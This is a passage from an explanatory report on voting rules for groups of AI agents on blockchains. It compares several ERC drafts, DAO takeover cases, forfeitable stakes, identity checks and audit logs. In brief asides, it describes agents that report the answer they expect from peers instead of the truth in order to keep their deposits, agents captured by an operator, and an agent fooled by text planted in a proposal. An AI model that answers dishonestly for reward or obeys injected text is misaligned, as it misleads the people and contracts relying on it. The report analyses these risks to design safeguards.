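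The same goes for appeals. Suppose a group allows three days for an appeal, and its treasury contract pays out as soon as the registry shows a result. If an appeal succeeds on the second day, the record is corrected, but the money has already been paid out. Either the registry has to hold back the result or the treasury contract has to delay payment until the time for appeals is over.

Leaving the action to other contracts has the advantage that each can set its own conditions. A contract could pay small bills at once but wait two weeks before changing its own administrator, whereas most DAOs apply the same timelock to a routine grant and the removal of the whole treasury. But if many contracts rely on one registry, whoever captures the group gains control of all of them. At Neutron, a single network vote overrode the multisig that protected two separate applications.

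### ERC-8001 needs everyone's consent

*ERC-8001* (Bryan, 2025) is much stricter. One agent posts a proposed action with a list of participants and an expiry time. Each participant signs an acceptance, which can have its own expiry time. The action can go ahead only when everyone on the list has accepted and nothing has expired. The contract also rejects an action that doesn't match the fingerprint of the one they signed. That check covers the instructions but not the code of other contracts they call, so it might not have stopped the swap at Tornado Cash.

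Most ways of capturing a DAO fail when a fixed list of participants must all agree. Low turnout blocks a proposal instead of helping it pass, and a late swing in votes can't override a refusal. Extra identities don't help an attacker, because every honest participant still has to accept. Dal Bó's nearly free takeover also fails, because any participant can block the proposal by refusing.

However, the proposer writes the list, and only the proposer's own address has to be on it. A contract that holds common funds must therefore check for itself that the right parties have signed. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a draft about human approval of risky actions by agents, handles this better. It has whoever relies on the approvals independently set the policy and the directory of approvers, and it requires the approvers to be different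 people with different keys.

Unanimity is also weak against shared errors. In the earlier example, nine agents are each wrong 10% of the time and give the same answer on 39% of questions. A majority would approve about 3.95% of bad proposals. If all nine had to agree, they would still approve 3.9%, because they make nearly all of those mistakes together. They would also block about 41% of good proposals, compared with 4% under majority rule. Unanimity would therefore block many more good proposals for almost no extra protection, unless the danger comes from a dishonest member rather than a shared mistake.

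ERC-8001 has no delay and no appeal. Before execution, only the proposer can cancel, and the standard defines no way for a participant to withdraw an acceptance. If an agent discovers a problem after signing, it must rely on its acceptance expiring in time or the proposer agreeing to cancel. Bryan leaves majority thresholds, deposits and reputation to optional add-ons, so a group that finds unanimity too slow will itself have to solve the older problems of voting.

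In a forum thread also called *ERC-8001*, Bryan describes one such addition, which limits what agents can do even when they all agree. It restricts payments to approved recipients, caps each payment and gives each agent a daily budget. Changing the limits takes two days, and a guardian can veto the change. In Bryan's example, an agent that manages $100 million has a budget of $10,000 a day, so an attacker who took it over would get only $10,000.

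The cap limits the loss from one agent to $10,000 a day. If ten agents shared a weakness and nobody noticed for a month, the loss would be $3 million. That would still be far better than what happened at BonkDAO, where one proposal moved nearly everything. The two-day wait matters as much as the cap, because a majority that can lift a limit immediately isn't bound by it. Abracadabra's managers showed this when they rewrote their own quorum. The cap also slows honest spending, and a $500,000 grant would take 50 days to pay from one agent's budget. Bryan had deployed the addition only on a test network and was still looking for an auditor.

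### ERC-8033 pays for agreement

Parikh and Ross (2025), in *ERC-8033*, want councils of agents to answer questions for smart contracts, for instance to settle a bet on a prediction market. The person who asks sets a reward, a deposit and the number of agents. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Any agent can join by putting down the deposit and submitting a sealed answer.
2. The agents reveal their answers. Parikh and Ross recommend going ahead only if more than half of them do.
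3. A judge, which is another agent and preferably a random choice from a separate pool, combines the answers into a final one and explains its reasoning.
4. Agents whose answers the judge accepts share the reward and get their deposits back. The others lose theirs.

Sealing the answers stops agents from copying one another. The experiments on debate suggest this is worth doing, because agents often gave up correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning. But sealing doesn't prevent agents from making the same mistakes because they were trained similarly. Reid and colleagues cite a test by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

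Deposits may even make shared errors worse. The judge is supposed to look for consensus and reward the majority, so if three of five agents make the same mistake, the two that were right lose their money. An agent then does best by giving the answer it expects from the others, whether or not that answer is true.

Deposits can also be tiny compared with what depends on the answer, much like the votes at Term Finance. Suppose five agents each deposit $1,000 and a $1 million market relies on their answer. An operator who controls three of the five agents risks $3,000, and gets it back if the judge follows the majority. Whoever asks the question could demand larger deposits, but can't know which other contracts will later rely on the answer.

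Parikh and Ross considered weighted voting but preferred a judge, because a judge can interpret open-ended answers and give reasons. A single judge has a lot of power, though, and has to read text written by parties with money at stake. Selecting the judge at random helps only to the extent that the judges in the pool are independent of each other. If one operator runs 30% of them, it has a 30% chance of supplying the judge for any given question.

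An optional dispute stage would reduce that risk. Someone who objects would deposit perhaps one and a half to two times the original amount, and a second judge with a better reputation would review the case. If the operator also controls 30% of those judges, the chance that it supplies both judges is 9%. But someone has to notice the bad answer and be willing to risk the deposit. The nearest equivalent in DAOs is optimistic certification, which Pahari and colleagues found in only two of 48 DAOs, CoW Protocol and SuperRare, so there is little experience to draw on.

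In October 2025, reviewers asked for clearer rules for choosing the judge and reaching a result, according to *EIP Editing Office Hour (EIP + ERC) Meeting #77, Oct 28, 2025*. The draft still lets whoever builds a council set the quorum, the length of each stage and the division of rewards.

| | ERC-8436 | ERC-8001 | ERC-8033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may vote | Authorised agents, people or contracts | Participants on the proposer's list | Any agent that puts down a deposit, until the seats are full |
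| Weight of each vote | Not reported | Equal, since everyone must accept | No fixed weights; a judge combines the answers |
| Delay before action | Not reported; other contracts carry out the result | None required | None, unless the council adds a dispute stage |
| Who can cancel | Not reported | The proposer before execution, anyone after expiry | Nobody, though a question fails if too few agents reveal answers |
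| Appeal | Yes | No | Optional, to a second judge |
| Latest known status | Draft (October 2026) | Marked Review in May 2026, but Final according to Bryan | Draft (February 2026) |

### Who can enforce the rules

Rules like these help only if somebody can make the agents' operators follow them. Reid and colleagues, who work at Gradient Institute, wrote their August 2026 framework for the Australian government. They sort groups of agents into three tiers by the least governance that any two agents in the group have in common:

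| Tier | Who sets the rules | What an agent's trust in others rests on | What a deployer can't do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The organisation that deploys every agent | Knowing where they came from | Very little, since it can change or stop any of them |
| Federation | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform they all use | The agreement or the platform | Inspect or stop other members' agents, or reverse a completed deal |
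| Open environment | Nobody, though participants may adopt common standards | Whatever it can verify | Make anyone else accept any rules at all |

When nine agents have only two opinions among them, a company that runs all nine can choose more varied models and test whether that helps. In a federation, each member picks its own model, and many will probably pick from the same few providers. Members can't find out how much their models overlap unless the federation's agreement requires everyone to disclose theirs. In an open environment, nobody can impose a disclosure requirement.

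Mistakes also become harder to undo. A single organisation can restore its own system to an earlier state, but reversing a binding deal between its agent and another company's agent takes that company's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which are much slower than the agents. Cosmos Hub's validators trapped part of the money stolen through Neutron, but only by agreeing to halt a whole blockchain.

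A DAO with freely traded tokens doesn't fit neatly into these tiers. Its software binds every member to the same voting rules, as in a federation, but anyone can join by buying tokens. Many of the takeovers exploited this combination. A federation that vets each organisation before admitting its agents would block the cheapest routes to a takeover, though an existing member could still bring in more than its share of agents. ERC-8001's fixed list suits a federation, while ERC-8033 lets in anyone with a deposit and so has the problems of an open environment.

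Organisations can also change tiers without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a company's internal system becomes a mixed one when a customer or supplier starts using an agent to deal with it. They concluded from talks with companies in mid-2026 that few organisations had deliberately connected their agents to one another. Most of these voting rules are therefore being written before many groups exist to use them, which leaves time to improve them but little evidence of what works.

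### Stakes that agents can forfeit

Alqithami's January 2026 survey of agents on blockchains lists three remedies that could support any of these rules: audit records, verified identity, and stakes that an agent's operator can forfeit.

DAOs have plenty of experience with locking votes but very little with confiscating them. A lock at Curve costs a bad voter money only if the token's price falls. At Neutron the whole stake was too cheap to matter, and at Steem the exchanges staked their customers' coins. Forfeiture is a stronger threat because the voter loses the stake even if the price holds. If a cheat who gets caught gains nothing and loses the stake, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

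*stake > gain from cheating × (chance of escaping ÷ chance of getting caught)*

Deterring a cheat that stands to gain $1 million from a decision takes a stake of about $111,000 if the chance of getting caught is 90%, but over $4 million if the chance is 20%. Better detection therefore deters cheating more effectively than a bigger stake, and it doesn't shut out honest agents whose owners can't afford one.

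Taking deposits from agents that cheat also requires someone to decide which agents cheated. Steem's block producers disabled the votes of coins they considered dangerous, and the coins' new owner treated this as an attack on his property and forced the producers out. The decision would be even harder with AI agents, because an agent that approved a theft may have been fooled by text in the proposal. Its owner would then lose the deposit without having done anything dishonest.

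### Verified identity

Identity checks have a longer record in DAOs, and much of it is discouraging. Idena largely stopped people from inventing extra voters, but operators then paid real people for control of their accounts. Optimism's Citizens' House checked its members carefully but closed before it faced a hostile proposal. Checks have worked better for holding a few people responsible, as with the signed agreements that bind ENS's Security Council.

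An agent's identity may be even easier to sell than a person's. Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *ERC-8004* describes a registry where each agent's identity is a transferable token, so a buyer could acquire an agent that others already trust. Different addresses are also weak evidence that two agents are independent. A contract can check that the addresses differ, but not whether one person funded both, as a participant in the forum thread *ERC-8183* points out.

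*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* would let an agent prove that a verified person stands behind it without revealing who that is. This could make it harder for one person to control many voting agents, but people could still rent out their credentials. Bryan (2025), in *ERC-8107*, proposes that agents vouch for one another, with trust passing along a chain from one agent to the next. Someone who captured a well-trusted agent could use it to vouch for other agents.

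Verifying an agent's identity can be more useful in a federation, because a verified agent belongs to an organisation that has signed an agreement. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability don't deter an agent, so each agent needs a party that is accountable for it.

### Audit records

A public blockchain already keeps a nearly perfect record of who voted for what. Researchers used it to identify the exchanges behind the Steem takeover and the group behind Proposal 289, but only after the votes. The record prevented losses at hyUSD and at the DAO that Binance warned, where somebody was watching and members still had time to act.

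Some proposals would record more than agents' votes. Under *ERC-8301*, contracts would enforce voting among agents and keep a chain of evidence that anyone could follow from the original task to the result. Reid and colleagues recommend logging each message and what each agent inferred from it, so that an investigator can find where a false claim started. In a federation, members would first have to agree to share their logs, which may contain business secrets.

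Public ballots also help vote buyers. If a group recorded its ballots in ERC-8436's registries and outsiders could read them before a buyer had to pay, its votes would be easier to buy. Encrypting the ballots and giving an auditor the key would make buying votes riskier, but the group would then depend on the auditor's honesty, as MACI depends on its coordinator's.
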